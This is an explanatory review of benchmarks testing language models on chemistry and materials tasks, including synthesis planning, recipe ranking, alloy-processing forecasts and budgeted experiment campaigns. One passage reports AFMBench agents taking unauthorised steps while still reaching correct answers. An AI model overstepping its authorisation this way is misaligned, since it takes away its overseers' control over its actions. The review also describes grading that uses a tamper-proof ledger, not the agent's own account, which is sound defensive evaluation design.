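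The ten models each met 70–83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28–46% of those for analysing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 2.2 out of 4. Errors in operating the instruments accounted for only about 1.5% of the unmet criteria, whereas faulty code had been GPT-4o's main problem on AFMBench. Newer models are probably better at operating instruments, but the virtual instruments are also more forgiving, since they mostly lack noise and drift and cannot break.

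Cai and colleagues then gave nine of the ten combinations a clean set of recorded data and asked only for the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 met 79% of the analysis criteria, up from 46%, and GPT-5.3-Codex met 81%, up from 44%. These models can evidently do much of the analysis, but do it less well after running the experiment themselves. A long session may distract them, or they may have collected poor data. The test can't show which, because it removed both possible causes at once. Neither this test nor LabOSBench included the strongest models of late 2026.

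### Scoring a written procedure

The simplest way to score a written procedure is to compare its wording with a reference text. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count shared words or phrases. One version of ROUGE calculates

recall = matching words ÷ words in the reference.

Suppose the reference for step 4 is "Dissolve the crude solid in 30 mL of boiling water and cool the solution in ice." If a model writes the same sentence with 300 in place of 30, it matches 15 of the 16 words and scores 94%, although the procedure would produce no crystals. A model that writes "Recrystallise the product from about 30 mL of hot water, then chill it" gives a sound instruction but matches only five words and scores 31%. *ChemLLM* criticizes these metrics because an answer in a similar style can score well despite factual errors.

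Automatic rules can check the chemistry more directly. In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had models fill in the intermediate steps of their reasoning in expert-designed templates, then checked those steps with fixed chemical rules. Models often followed the template but failed the checks, or reached the right answer with weak reasoning. Such rules take little effort to run and are consistent, but they would catch the 300 millilitres only if one of them compared the volume of water with the amount of product.

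An expert can write a rubric that allows for different wording and gives partial credit. Applying it to hundreds of answers takes time, so benchmark designers often use a language model to do the grading. Cai and colleagues did so for all 1,850 of their runs. A second model regraded 207 of them, and its grades largely matched the first model's. But two models can make the same mistakes, and the researchers had not yet broadly compared the models' grades with those of human graders.

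Carrying out the procedure is the most direct test, but the result depends on what the researchers check. In some AFMBench trials, the agent's final answer was correct even though it had taken unauthorised steps, so checking only the answer would have missed a safety problem. The result also depends on who carries out the procedure. A robot following the faulty paracetamol procedure would get a clear solution and no product, but an experienced chemist would probably notice the problem, boil off most of the water and get crystals.

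## How well do models plan the making and processing of materials?

A chemist planning a drug molecule can work backwards one bond at a time, because a typical reaction changes a few bonds and leaves the rest of the molecule alone. This is harder with solids. When mixed powders react in a furnace, the original crystals break down and new ones grow where the particles touch, often after unintended intermediate compounds form. Chemists have no accepted theory for working out these steps in reverse, so they depend on precedent, experience and trial and error.

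Noh, Na and colleagues (2026) add in *MSP-LLM* that a planner usually starts with only a chemical formula. The same formula can describe several crystals with different arrangements of atoms, and it doesn't determine which reactions will produce them. According to research that van Tilborg and colleagues cite, energy calculations can reliably identify a reaction's product only if it is more stable than all its competitors by a clear margin, which is true of about 15% of the reactions examined.

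The result also depends on how the sample was processed. Two samples of the same composition can have different crystal structures, grain sizes and strengths if they were milled, heated or cooled differently.

### A plan for barium titanate

A typical plan for making barium titanate from barium carbonate and titanium dioxide would be:

1. Weigh out 19.7 grams of barium carbonate and 8.0 grams of titanium dioxide (0.1 moles of each) and mill them together.
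2. Heat the powder at about 1,100 °C for a few hours. It should lose 4.4 grams of carbon dioxide, leaving 23.3 grams of barium titanate.
3. Grind the powder again and press it into a disc.
4. Heat the disc at about 1,300 °C until it is dense.

Some benchmarks abbreviate the operations as mix → heat → mix → shape → sinter. The order matters because if the chemist pressed the disc before the first heating, escaping carbon dioxide could leave it porous or cracked. If the first milling was poor, barium-rich patches could form Ba₂TiO₄ instead. A hotter or longer firing might fix that, but it would also make the grains larger, which changes the electrical properties.

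Published recipes for barium titanate vary widely. Prein and colleagues compared 24 of them with 24 recipes from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model's temperatures and times clustered tightly around the average, while the published recipes had a second cluster of calcination temperatures and some much longer heating times. Combining recipes from three different models came closer to the published range, so repeated answers from one model can suggest more agreement on heating conditions than the published recipes show.

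### Precursors and firing temperatures

In 2025, Prein and colleagues tested seven language models on precursors and firing temperatures, the two parts of a recipe that are easiest to score. Each task had 1,000 test cases from recipes that software had extracted from published papers. The prompts included 40 worked examples, and the models had no further training for either task.

A precursor answer counted only if it matched the recorded set exactly. For temperatures, the table gives the average difference from the recorded value.

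| Model | Precursors right, first answer | Precursors right, first five answers | Calcination error | Sintering error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.8% | 66.1% | 126 °C | 105 °C |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 53.5% | 63.7% | 132 °C | 106 °C |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.1% | 64.2% | 136 °C | 103 °C |
| Grok 3 Mini | 52.2% | 66.8% | 152 °C | 131 °C |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 52.0% | 61.7% | 137 °C | 114 °C |
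| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.4% | 62.0% | 127 °C | 101 °C |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 50.7% | 58.0% | 143 °C | 132 °C |

The models' first suggestions for precursors were about equally accurate. Exact-match scoring probably understates their success because it counts valid alternatives as wrong, such as another cobalt oxide for making lithium cobalt oxide. Data contamination, however, may inflate the scores. Prein and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe the results as evidence that models can recall synthesis conditions.

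The temperature errors are easier to interpret beside a simple guess. Prein and colleagues also report *R*², which compares a model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(recorded − predicted)² / Σ(recorded − average)²

GPT-4.1 had an *R*² of 0.37 for calcination, so its root-mean-square error was only about a fifth smaller than the error from always guessing the average (√(1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.79). Gemini did better on sintering, with an error almost two-fifths smaller. Calcination may be harder to predict because it depends more on details the data omit, such as particle size. The researchers left out heating times because those depend heavily on each chemist's habits.

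### From precursors to a whole recipe

Noh and colleagues' system, MSP-LLM, plans both the precursors and the order of operations. It uses two small language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained on published recipes. The first classifies the target, for example as an oxide or an alloy, and then proposes precursors. The second receives the target and the precursors and arranges seven possible operations: mixing, drying, heating, sintering, annealing (heating to improve the crystal structure or relieve stress), quenching (rapid cooling) and shaping.

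Listing the precursors in the second model's prompt had little effect on its answers, so Noh and colleagues trained it to write out the precursors and their types before the operations. To check whether this worked, they replaced carbonates with oxides in 603 test cases. Oxides have no carbon dioxide to drive off, so the plans should need less heating. The number of heating steps fell by 10.0%, compared with 3.8% for a version without the extra training.

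The table shows how often a system's first ten answers included the recorded one, for materials whose formulas were absent from the training recipes. The general models had 40 worked examples. A whole plan counts as correct only if the precursors and every operation match the record.

| System | Precursors | Operations, given the right precursors | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.0% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
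| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.8% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, trained on the recipes | 86.1% | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| MSP-LLM, Llama version | 96.4% | 31.4% | 23.2% |

The operations were the main obstacle. In half of all test cases, MSP-LLM found the right precursors but not the right sequence of operations. Its first answer matched the whole recorded plan 6.7% of the time, barely more often than copying the recipe of the most similar known material did (5.8%).

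The general models score very low partly because they are unfamiliar with the conventions for recording recipes. A paper may not mention that the chemist dried or reground a powder, and a sensible sequence that includes the unrecorded step is marked wrong. In *CondMSP* (Noh, Na and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from October, GPT-5.4 mini never gave the recorded sequence as its first answer when it had no examples. With 100 examples it did so 11.1% of the time, almost matching the 11.4% of the new specialised system, CondMSP. The examples probably taught it more about how the dataset describes recipes than about solid-state chemistry.

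Much of the specialised systems' success also comes from the most common sequences. CondMSP's first 30 answers included the recorded sequence for 96% of targets whose sequence was common in the training data, but only 2% of those whose sequence was rare.

MSP-LLM does considerably better under more lenient scoring, succeeding on 49% of targets within ten answers. This scoring requires only that the precursors overlap closely with the recorded set and that about three-quarters of the operations appear in the right order. But a plan with a serious mistake can still pass. For example, a plan for barium titanate that left out the first heating would pass because it would still have four of the five operations in order.

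MSP-LLM doesn't choose temperatures, so Noh and colleagues connected it to an existing prediction program. In one case where MSP-LLM had already found the right precursors and operations, for a compound related to barium titanate that contains calcium and tin, the combined system proposed heating at 1,108 °C and then 1,347 °C. The published recipe used 1,200 °C and 1,400 °C. The average error over all heating steps was 135 °C.

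CondMSP predicts the highest temperature, the longest heating time and whether the sample needs air, then decides which recipes to try. In a simulated furnace that holds eight samples, recipes can share a run only if their conditions match. With three runs per target, CondMSP's chosen recipes included the published one for 32.9% of targets, compared with 27.9% for MSP-LLM. The researchers didn't fire any samples, so these figures measure agreement with the literature, not successful syntheses. CondMSP plans everything in advance, whereas the agents in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026) revise their plans as experiments finish.

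SyntMTE, a specialised temperature model, had a larger error in the CondMSP tests than in its original evaluation. Prein and colleagues trained it on published recipes and 28,548 recipes written by language models, and reported average errors of 73 °C for sintering and 98 °C for calcination. In the CondMSP tests, its error was 172 °C, against 132 °C for CondMSP. The two studies used different data, and CondMSP predicts only the highest temperature in a recipe, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the larger error is a reason not to expect SyntMTE to come within 73 °C on an unfamiliar material.

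Alternatives to matching published recipes are slow or limited. Experts took an average of 23 minutes to assess each predicted recipe in *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery* (2025), which introduced the benchmark AlchemyBench. In *Coupling Language Models with Physics-based Simulation for Synthesis of Inorganic Materials* (2026), Staley, Arbaugh and colleagues instead simulated the formation of niobium oxides. Language models proposed more workable routes than classical path-planning algorithms, but the researchers included those algorithms for contrast, not as serious competition. Many other techniques for making materials have no benchmark of their own, according to *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026).

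*Interpretable physics-informed retrieval-augmented generation language model* (2026) describes five new compounds that chemists made with guidance from a language model that retrieves published recipes. Like Coscientist's early successes, these syntheses don't reveal a failure rate. Measuring one requires a record of failed syntheses, which published papers rarely provide.

### Ranking recipes against 240 real syntheses

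Van Tilborg and colleagues, at the Paris materials company Altrove, created such a record by running the syntheses themselves. They tried to make each of eight target oxides using the same 30 heating profiles, which varied in peak temperature, duration, number of firings and atmosphere. They did not change the precursors for a given target.

They then showed GPT-5.6 Sol two recipes for the same target and asked which would give the purer product. For the battery electrolyte Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂, for example, one pair compared eight hours at 1,100 °C in air with four hours at 550 °C in a vacuum. The model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, in case it favoured whichever recipe came first. It had no tools and did not see the measured purities.

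The model picked the better recipe 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To find out which cues it used, the researchers repeated the test with some of the information removed. Accuracy fell to 68% without the names of the target and precursors, and to 56% without the temperatures.

In the table, a correlation near +1 means that hotter firing generally gave a purer product, and a negative value means the opposite.

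| Target | Earlier published syntheses | Correlation of purity with peak temperature | Accuracy, full recipe | Chemistry hidden | Temperature hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material 1 | None | −0.55 | 62% | 25% | 38% |
| Material 2 | None | +0.15 | 45% | 57% | 43% |
| Material 3 | None | +0.46 | 71% | 68% | 71% |
| Material 4 | Unclear | +0.76 | 73% | 76% | 44% |
| Material 5 | 1–3 | +0.61 | 75% | 71% | 63% |
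| Material 6 | 1–3 | +0.79 | 86% | 81% | 71% |
| Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂ | Many | +0.49 | 66% | 69% | 50% |
| Material 8 | Many | +0.85 | 85% | 81% | 57% |

GPT-5.6 Sol mostly relied on the rule that hotter is better. It chose the hotter recipe in 72% of the pairs that differed in peak temperature, and it did best on targets where the rule holds. For the six targets with the strongest positive correlations, hiding the chemistry lowered its average accuracy only from 76% to 74%.

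The results for Material 1 show that the model could also use chemistry. Hotter firing generally made this material less pure, but the model chose correctly 62% of the time. When it didn't know what the material was, it fell back on the temperature rule and its accuracy dropped to 25%. Without information about the atmosphere, its accuracy on Material 3 fell from 71% to 42%.

A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave similar overall results. Depending on its instructions, it chose the hotter recipe between 65% and 95% of the time, but its accuracy stayed between 71% and 73%. A laboratory could therefore get quite different recommendations from two prompts that score almost equally well on a benchmark.

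Accuracy was 62% on the three materials that nobody had reported making and 78% on the four known ones. The model may have memorised published recipes, but other explanations are possible. Purity had almost no average correlation with temperature among the new materials, so the rule the model used most was less useful. Two of them also never exceeded 41% purity, which left smaller differences in purity between recipes. On the third, Material 3, the model did better than on Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂, which has been in the literature for years. With only seven materials, a gap this large could easily be due to chance.

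The researchers also used the model's preferences to decide which recipes to try first. They scored the resulting order from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than random. The model averaged 0.74, and a simple rule that put the hottest and longest firings first averaged 0.72. On Material 1, however, the rule scored only 0.22, while the model scored 0.67. The language model's advice was most useful before any results were available. After about two rounds of experiments, a statistical model fitted to the measurements did as well as the language model.

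This is the best evidence so far on how well a language model can judge solid-state recipes, because it includes failures and some answers that cannot have been in the training data. But the task is much easier than planning, because the model never had to choose precursors or write a recipe. The 30 profiles also made temperature unusually important, so the result could be very different for a material whose synthesis depends mainly on a reactive precursor.

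### Predicting how an alloy responds to processing

Processing a metal after it has been made also takes planning. Rolling, heating and cooling change an alloy's internal structure, which determines its strength. To choose a treatment, a planner needs at least a rough idea of what each step will do.

MatScope, Dong and colleagues' November 2026 benchmark, tests this kind of judgment. Its main part contains 200 tasks based on published research, mostly on aluminium alloys and high-entropy alloys, which combine several metals in similar amounts. The researchers tested eleven deployments (models with particular settings), including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models had no tools or documents for this part.

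One task concerns an alloy of iron, cobalt, chromium and vanadium that has been heavily rolled and then heated at 750 °C for five minutes. The heat changes the arrangement of the atoms and makes new, undamaged grains grow, a process called recrystallization. In the published experiment, 99.9% of the alloy had the expected crystal structure and 57.8% had recrystallized. For these two figures, Astra predicted 100% and 50%, Fable 97% and 80%, and the related model GPT-6 Sol 95% and 25%. All three correctly predicted that the change of structure would be complete or almost complete, but their predictions for recrystallization varied widely.

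The deployments fully completed only 13.5% to 19.0% of the tasks, or 27 to 38 out of 200. Their average scores with partial credit were much higher, from 59% to 69%. Each task has five to six scored answers on average, and success can require several of them to meet a set standard, so errors compound as they do over the steps of a route. A model with a 70% chance of getting each of five required answers right would complete 17% of tasks. The completion rate is a reasonable measure if one wrong number would spoil a decision, but it understates what the models know.

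The kind of answer required made a larger difference than the choice of model. On 49 calculations for which the task supplied all the inputs, the deployments scored 92–99%. On 476 predictions of a value for a stated material condition, they scored only 23–31%. These predictions earn partial credit according to how close they are, so the scores don't mean that 23–31% were correct. But the errors themselves were large. Dong and colleagues measured them as

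factor error = the larger of estimate ÷ measured value and measured value ÷ estimate.

Across 75 quantities, the median error was a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, depending on the deployment. Astra was wrong by a factor of ten or more on 26 predictions, and Fable on 23.

The models often gave a good explanation but an inaccurate number. For an aluminium alloy strengthened with titanium carbide particles, Astra and Fable both correctly explained the particles' role. But Astra estimated the distance between clusters of particles at 0.5 micrometres and Fable estimated it at 2 micrometres, when the measured distance was 6. In an earlier test of nanomaterial synthesis (Pu, Lin and Chen, 2025, in *Mechanisms of Matter*), the best models showed a related gap, scoring 62% on multiple-choice questions but only 35% when they had to fill in the missing term.

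Average errors can hide mistakes in the direction of a change. DeepSeek Pro had to predict a temperature correction for four compositions and answered −40 degrees for each. The measured corrections were +61, +55, +36 and +5. The prediction was almost exactly the average size of these corrections, but it had the wrong sign every time and did not vary between compositions. It would not help someone choose a composition, and it would lead them to adjust the furnace temperature in the wrong direction.

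Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave inconsistent answers when Dong and colleagues asked them for the same values three times. Across the 19 comparable cases for each model, the median range of answers was about five times the error allowed for full marks. A planner comparing two similar treatments could reverse its choice by asking again.

A metallurgist would find it hard to estimate some of these values without looking them up, and many depend on details of the sample. The reference value is usually a single published measurement, which another laboratory might not reproduce exactly. This variation could explain some near misses, but not tenfold errors. A larger uncertainty is whether the results apply beyond these two groups of alloys. Ceramics, polymers and battery materials pose different problems, and Dong and colleagues refined the questions during development, so the 200 tasks aren't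 a random sample of what a materials laboratory needs to know.

### Looking for help in the literature

In the second part of MatScope, Astra and Fable could look for similar experiments, as a metallurgist would when unable to estimate a value. This part covered 20 tasks on which both models had failed some of the questions, and allowed three searches and a total of eight actions per task. Dong and colleagues removed the papers that contained the answers, so the models had to adapt evidence from related work.

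The literature helped only slightly. Astra's score on the failed questions rose from 17.8% to 19.4%, an increase small enough to be chance, and Fable's rose from 15.2% to 19.4%. Neither model fully solved any of the tasks. Of the 59 numerical answers, 14 of Astra's became more accurate and 17 became less accurate, while 26 of Fable's became more accurate and 23 became less accurate.

One task asked how many loading cycles an alloy would survive. After searching, Fable lowered its estimate at high stress from 150,000 to 100,000, close to the measured 106,000. At lower stress it kept its estimate of 3 million, four times the measured 740,000. In another task, it searched and found the correct strength of an alloy after heat treatment, 386 megapascals, but compared it with 320 instead of the alloy's actual strength before treatment, 299. That gives an increase of 21% instead of the correct 29%.

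The test may understate how much a better search could help, because the models could read passages from only 1,972 of the 25,325 works searched. Even the small gains may not all come from the search. The models had already failed these questions, and their responses vary between attempts, so some answers would probably have improved on a second try without any search. Dong and colleagues compared the new answers only with the original ones.

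### Revising forecasts as measurements arrive

The last part of MatScope follows 20 research projects through a series of measurements. A model first forecasts all the results. It then receives the real values one at a time and can revise its remaining forecasts. For example, it might be given an alloy's grain size and the amount of dissolved metal before revising its forecast of the alloy's strength.

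Dong and colleagues compared each model's first forecasts of 48 numerical results with its last forecasts before it saw the answers. Astra's score rose from 32.0% to 37.5%, a change that could again be due to chance, and Fable's rose from 21.4% to 37.7%. Fable therefore made better use of the measurements, but its final score was only about the same as Astra's.

New evidence sometimes made estimates much more accurate. As an aluminium alloy stretches, defects called dislocations build up in its crystals. Astra at first underestimated their density at 5% strain by 87%. When given the measurements from earlier stages, it produced a new estimate that was only 7% too high.

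Other forecasts improved at first and then got worse. For the tensile strength of another aluminium alloy, Astra began at 445 megapascals, then moved to 435 and 430 as measurements arrived, close to the true value of 431.3. After receiving more information about the alloy's structure, it went back to 445. Fable made a similar mistake with the size of surface features on a heated metal film, lowering its estimate from 290 to 115 nanometres and then raising it to 140, although the true size was 51.

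Astra's final forecast was closer to the actual result than its first on 16 of the 48 results and further away on nine. Fable's was closer on 21 and further away on 14. Seven of Astra's first forecasts received top marks, and four of those kept them throughout, as did one of Fable's three. These numbers are too small to rank the two models, but they show a risk for a laboratory that asks a model to update its plan after every measurement, since the latest forecast may be worse than the one before it.

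One project also required the model to choose a treatment that would give the alloy certain minimum strengths. Fable chose the same treatment as the published study, but it predicted strengths below those minimums and acknowledged the shortfall. A test that scored only the final choice would have given Fable full marks despite the predicted shortfall.

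## Can models choose which experiments to run on a fixed budget?

In MatScope's forecasting test, models received measurements in an order that somebody else had chosen. In a campaign, the model uses the results so far to propose each new batch of experiments until the budget runs out. Chemists look for better catalysts and reaction conditions in the same way. In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm or a language model chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, so the loop can run without people.

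### Exploration, exploitation and Bayesian optimization

Every round involves a trade-off between exploitation (staying close to the best experiment so far) and exploration (trying unfamiliar conditions). Exploitation will probably give good results but may miss a better region elsewhere. Exploration occasionally finds such a region, but most of its experiments give poor results.

The standard algorithm for balancing the two is Bayesian optimization, the main rival to language models in this kind of task. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For each untried experiment, the model gives a prediction *μ* and an uncertainty *σ*, which grows with distance from the experiments already done. An acquisition function combines these two numbers into a priority. Two common ones are

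upper confidence bound = *μ* + *βσ*

expected improvement = average of max(*y* − best result so far, 0)

Here *β* sets how much weight uncertainty gets, and the average covers all the results *y* that the model considers possible.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. The model predicts 72% for one untried set of conditions, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and 65% for another, with an uncertainty of 15. With *β* = 1, the upper confidence bounds are 74 and 80. The expected improvements, if the uncertainty follows a bell curve, are 2.2 and 3.8 points. The second experiment scores higher under both rules, even though its predicted yield is lower. With *β* = 0, the first rule would only exploit, and would favor the experiment with the 72% prediction.

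Bayesian optimization needs no chemical knowledge and little computing power, so a language model has to beat it to be worth using. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, compared the two on six sets of reactions for which every combination of conditions had a recorded result. They recommend language models for choosing among many discrete options, such as ligands and solvents, on a tight budget, and Bayesian optimization for continuous quantities, several simultaneous goals or unfamiliar chemistry.

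A November 2026 experiment with a real robot complicates the advice about continuous quantities. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, by Qin, Wu and colleagues, the robot mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water to match a target's absorption of light at three wavelengths. Bayesian optimization chose the mixtures in one set of campaigns, and Claude Opus 5, which could run Python code, chose them in the other. Claude's prompt didn't mention colour. Claude matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimization needed 21 and 34 for the first two and failed to match the third within its budget of 48.

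Much of the agent's lead probably came from choosing better first experiments. It first tested an equal mixture and then each liquid on its own, whereas the optimizer began with 12 random mixtures. The agent also fitted simple curves to the results. Such curves suit dyes because absorption rises roughly in proportion to concentration. Each method ran only one campaign per target, and an optimizer with better starting mixtures might have done as well.

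### How Autonomous Science Bench works

Wen and Liu built their six campaigns from published experiments: two in biology, two in chemistry and two in materials science. Each campaign has a pool of experiments that the agent can order, some starting data, and hidden results. In each of *R* rounds, the agent submits a batch of exactly *b* experiments that it hasn't ordered before and receives their results, so its total budget is *R* × *b* experiments. After the last round, it submits a program that predicts the result of any experiment. The grader tests this program on separate experiments that the agent could never order.

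To pass, an agent must order enough good experiments (the discovery gate), and its program must be able to rank the unseen experiments (the learning gate).

The agents are general-purpose coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, with up to eight hours per campaign. The "laboratory" is a separate program that holds the recorded results and enforces the batch size and the ban on repeats. It records every order in a ledger that the agent cannot alter, and the grader uses this ledger instead of the agent's account.

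Wen and Liu also checked that an agent couldn't easily pass without experimenting well. An agent that does nothing must fail, and so must any program that predicts without requesting experiments. Selection rules that ignore the results must fail on at least 90% of the alternative ways of dividing or ordering the data. A reference solution, using a strategy that a scientist in the field would recognize, must pass both gates by at least 10%.

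The campaign on magnetic alloys of iron, cobalt and nickel shows why such checks matter. The published work points towards equal mixtures of cobalt and nickel. An agent that tested the 64 alloys closest to that mixture, without looking at any results, would find 39 of the 60 best alloys in the pool. Wen and Liu therefore require good alloys from each of two separate peaks. In the Suzuki campaign, however, the reference solution passed on only 18 of 24 alternative splits of the data, and the thresholds depend on the starting data. Wen and Liu estimate that an expert would need 8 to 12 hours per campaign, but they report no human scores.

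### The Suzuki campaign, round by round

The agent starts with 1,152 recorded yields for three couplings of 6-chloroquinoline. Chlorine compounds react less readily in Suzuki couplings and need different ligands, the molecules that attach to the palladium and tune its reactivity. The best conditions in the starting data may therefore work poorly for the other twelve pairs of starting materials. Each pair has 384 possible sets of conditions, made from 12 ligand, 8 base and 4 solvent options, which gives 4,608 reactions across the twelve pairs. The agent can order from 2,764 of these, and the grader keeps the other 1,844 for the final test.

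A reaction counts as a standout if its conditions are among the 24 best for its own pair, so an agent cannot pass by ordering only the easiest pairs. The pool contains 168 standouts, and the agent must find at least 32 with its 192 orders.

Ordering 48 reactions at random in the first round would yield about three standouts (48 × 168/2,764 ≈ 2.9). A sensible first batch tries different types of ligand across several pairs. In the three later rounds, 29% of the reactions ordered in successful trials were standouts, compared with 13% in unsuccessful ones. That is about 42 standouts per successful trial and 19 per unsuccessful one, so a typical successful trial would have passed the discovery gate even without its first batch.

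After the fourth round, the agent's program ranks the 1,844 unseen reactions. The grader scores the top 100 with NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives most credit for putting the best reactions first:

NDCG@*k* = (1/*Z*) Σ max(*yᵢ* − *τ*, 0) / log₂(*i* + 1), for *i* = 1 to *k*

Here *yᵢ* is the true result of the reaction in position *i*, and *τ* is a baseline; results below it add nothing to the score. *Z* is the sum for a perfect ranking, so the maximum score is 1.

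For example, take four reactions with yields of 90%, 60%, 30% and 5% and a baseline of 10%. They are worth 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Suppose the program ranks the 60% reaction first, the 5% reaction second and the 90% reaction third. For the top three positions, the sums are:

- program's ranking: 0.5/1 + 0/1.585 + 0.8/2 = 0.90
- perfect ranking: 0.8/1 + 0.5/1.585 + 0.2/2 = 1.22

The score is 0.90/1.22 = 0.74. Swapping the 60% and 90% reactions would raise it to 0.86.

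The Suzuki campaign requires an NDCG of 0.37. A model fitted only to the starting data typically scores about 0.16, so the agent has to learn from its own experiments. GPT-6 Astra passed all three of its trials, finding 41, 51 and 57 standouts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed two trials and failed one. In the failed trial, its predictions were good, but it found only 30 standouts, two fewer than required.

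### Results across the campaigns

Wen and Liu tested ten combinations of model and agent software, with three trials per campaign. Only 51 of the 180 trials passed. In the other 129, the agent missed only the discovery gate 29 times, only the learning gate 34 times and both gates 66 times. The pattern differed sharply between the four chemistry and materials campaigns:

| Campaign | Experiments ordered | Passed, of 30 | Missed discovery only | Missed learning only | Missed both |
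|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper alloys that turn carbon dioxide into propylene | 60 of 736 | 6 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Suzuki couplings | 192 of 2,764 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Oxide catalysts for producing oxygen from water | 192 of 3,419 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| Magnetic iron–cobalt–nickel alloys | 64 of 604 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 21 |

The next table shows how many trials each model passed. The last column is the cost of running the model on all six campaigns divided by its number of passes. The first five models ran at the highest or second-highest reasoning effort.

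| Model | Propylene, of 3 | Suzuki, of 3 | Oxygen, of 3 | Magnets, of 3 | All six campaigns, of 18 | Cost per solved trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 13 (72%) | $14.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 (67%) | $14.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 (44%) | $6.45 |
| Muse Wonder | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 (39%) | $6.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 (28%) | $1.38 |
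| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 (11%) | $3.93 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 (11%) | $12.85 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (6%) | $21.89 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (6%) | $28.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The top two models, Astra and Opus 5.5, are too close to rank. Astra is ahead overall, but in chemistry and materials alone Opus 5.5 leads with nine passes out of 12 to Astra's eight. Both are clearly ahead of the smaller models, but neither is reliable enough to run a laboratory campaign on its own.

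GPT-5.6 Luna costs only $1.38 per solved trial, but this figure excludes the cost of the experiments. At their overall success rates, Luna would use 3.6 full experimental budgets for each success and Astra only 1.4. In a real laboratory, the extra reactions would probably cost far more than the $13 saved by using Luna.

### Why finding and predicting come apart

An agent can find good experiments without learning enough to predict the results of the others. In the propylene campaign, it needs to find only seven of the pool's 14 best alloys, and it can do this by identifying a few useful added metals and testing variations on them. Ranking 244 unseen alloys also requires knowing which metals don't help. The starting data can be misleading about this, because indium is inactive in an equal mixture with copper but is the best single addition in small amounts, while tin shows the opposite pattern.

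To demonstrate the problem, Wen and Liu used an artificial Suzuki agent that was given all the yields in advance. It ordered the 192 best reactions and found more than twice the required number of standouts. But a standard model trained on those reactions failed the learning gate, probably because they included too few poor results for it to learn what causes them.

The reverse happens when an agent spreads its experiments widely. It gets a good overall map but has fewer experiments left for the best regions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced the best ranking of any trial in the magnet campaign but still failed to find enough good alloys. Bayesian optimization can have the same weakness. When Wen and Liu ran the procedure from the original propylene study, its model passed the learning gate, but the search found only four of the seven alloys it needed.

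Feng, Torr and Andreis (2026), in *Online Surrogate Repair*, found a similar split on 40 artificial problems. They gave a predictive model 32 extra measurements, chosen either at random or by rules that target promising candidates. Random measurements improved the model's average accuracy slightly more. But targeted ones shrank the gap between the true optimum and the model's top-rated candidate by about 0.4 of the range of results, compared with 0.05 for random ones. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can find the best experiment.

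### Searching for stable materials

In the campaigns described so far, the agent chooses from a list. In *MADE* (Malik, Doherty and colleagues, 2026), planners invent crystal structures instead. Each planner receives three to five metallic elements and can test 50 structures. A machine-learned model, the oracle, estimates each structure's energy. A new structure counts as a discovery if its energy is at most 0.1 electronvolts per atom above that of the most stable combination of known materials with the same overall composition.

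MADE compares each planner with a baseline that places atoms at random:

acceleration factor = tests the baseline needs for *k* discoveries ÷ tests the planner needs

enhancement factor = planner's discoveries after *t* tests ÷ baseline's discoveries

If the baseline needs 40 tests to find four materials and a planner needs 8 tests, the acceleration factor is 5. The table gives averages over 30 sets of elements. Chemeleon is a specialised model that generates crystal structures, and the energy filter is a faster, less accurate method related to the oracle.

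| Planner | Acceleration | Enhancement | Tests that gave a discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random structures | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12% |
| Random structures; GPT-5.1 picks the composition | 1.2 | 1.5 | 12% |
| Chemeleon; random composition | 1.7 | 1.7 | 19% |
| Chemeleon; GPT-5.1 picks the composition | 3.9 | 3.3 | 26% |
| Chemeleon with the energy filter, no language model | 6.4 | 5.3 | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 agent with all tools | 5.4 | 6.0 | 40% |
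| GPT-5.1 agent without the energy filter | 6.6 | 6.8 | 46% |

The full agent did about as well as the best pipeline without a language model, and slightly better without the energy filter. Malik and colleagues suggest that the filter's rankings may have misled the agent. They also found that planning helped more as the number of elements grew. The agent did better than the filtered pipeline on halides, where 82% of its tests gave a discovery compared with 68%, but worse on oxides, at 40% compared with 50%.

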